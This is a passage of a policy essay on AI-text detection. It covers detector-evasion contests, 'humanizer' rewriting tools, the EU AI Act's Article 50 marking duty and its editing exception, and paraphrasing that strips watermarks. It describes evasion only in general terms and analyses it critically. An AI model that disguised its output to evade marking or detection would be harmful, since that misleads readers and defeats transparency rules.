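Contests let researchers compare attacks without distributing a tool. ELOQUENT's organizers need only the finished texts, not the generators or the prompts. But the rules don't stop teams from publishing them afterwards, as Galat and Rizoiu did with their prompts. A contest could ask entrants to wait until developers have retrained their detectors on the submitted texts.

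### A legal duty to mark AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act instead places duties on those who generate or publish synthetic content. Companies that provide systems for generating synthetic text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake in a professional capacity must generally disclose it. The same applies to AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to comply with the marking duty.

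A humanizer generates text too, so Article 50 seems to cover it. But the marking duty doesn't apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. A company whose humanizer preserves meaning might try to rely on that exception, and a propagandist running a downloaded model can ignore the law.

Rewriting a text can also remove its marks, as happened to the watermarks in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*. The duty should still make undisguised AI content easier to recognize without guessing from style. But an unmarked text could be either human writing or successfully disguised AI text, and a detector would still have to tell them apart.
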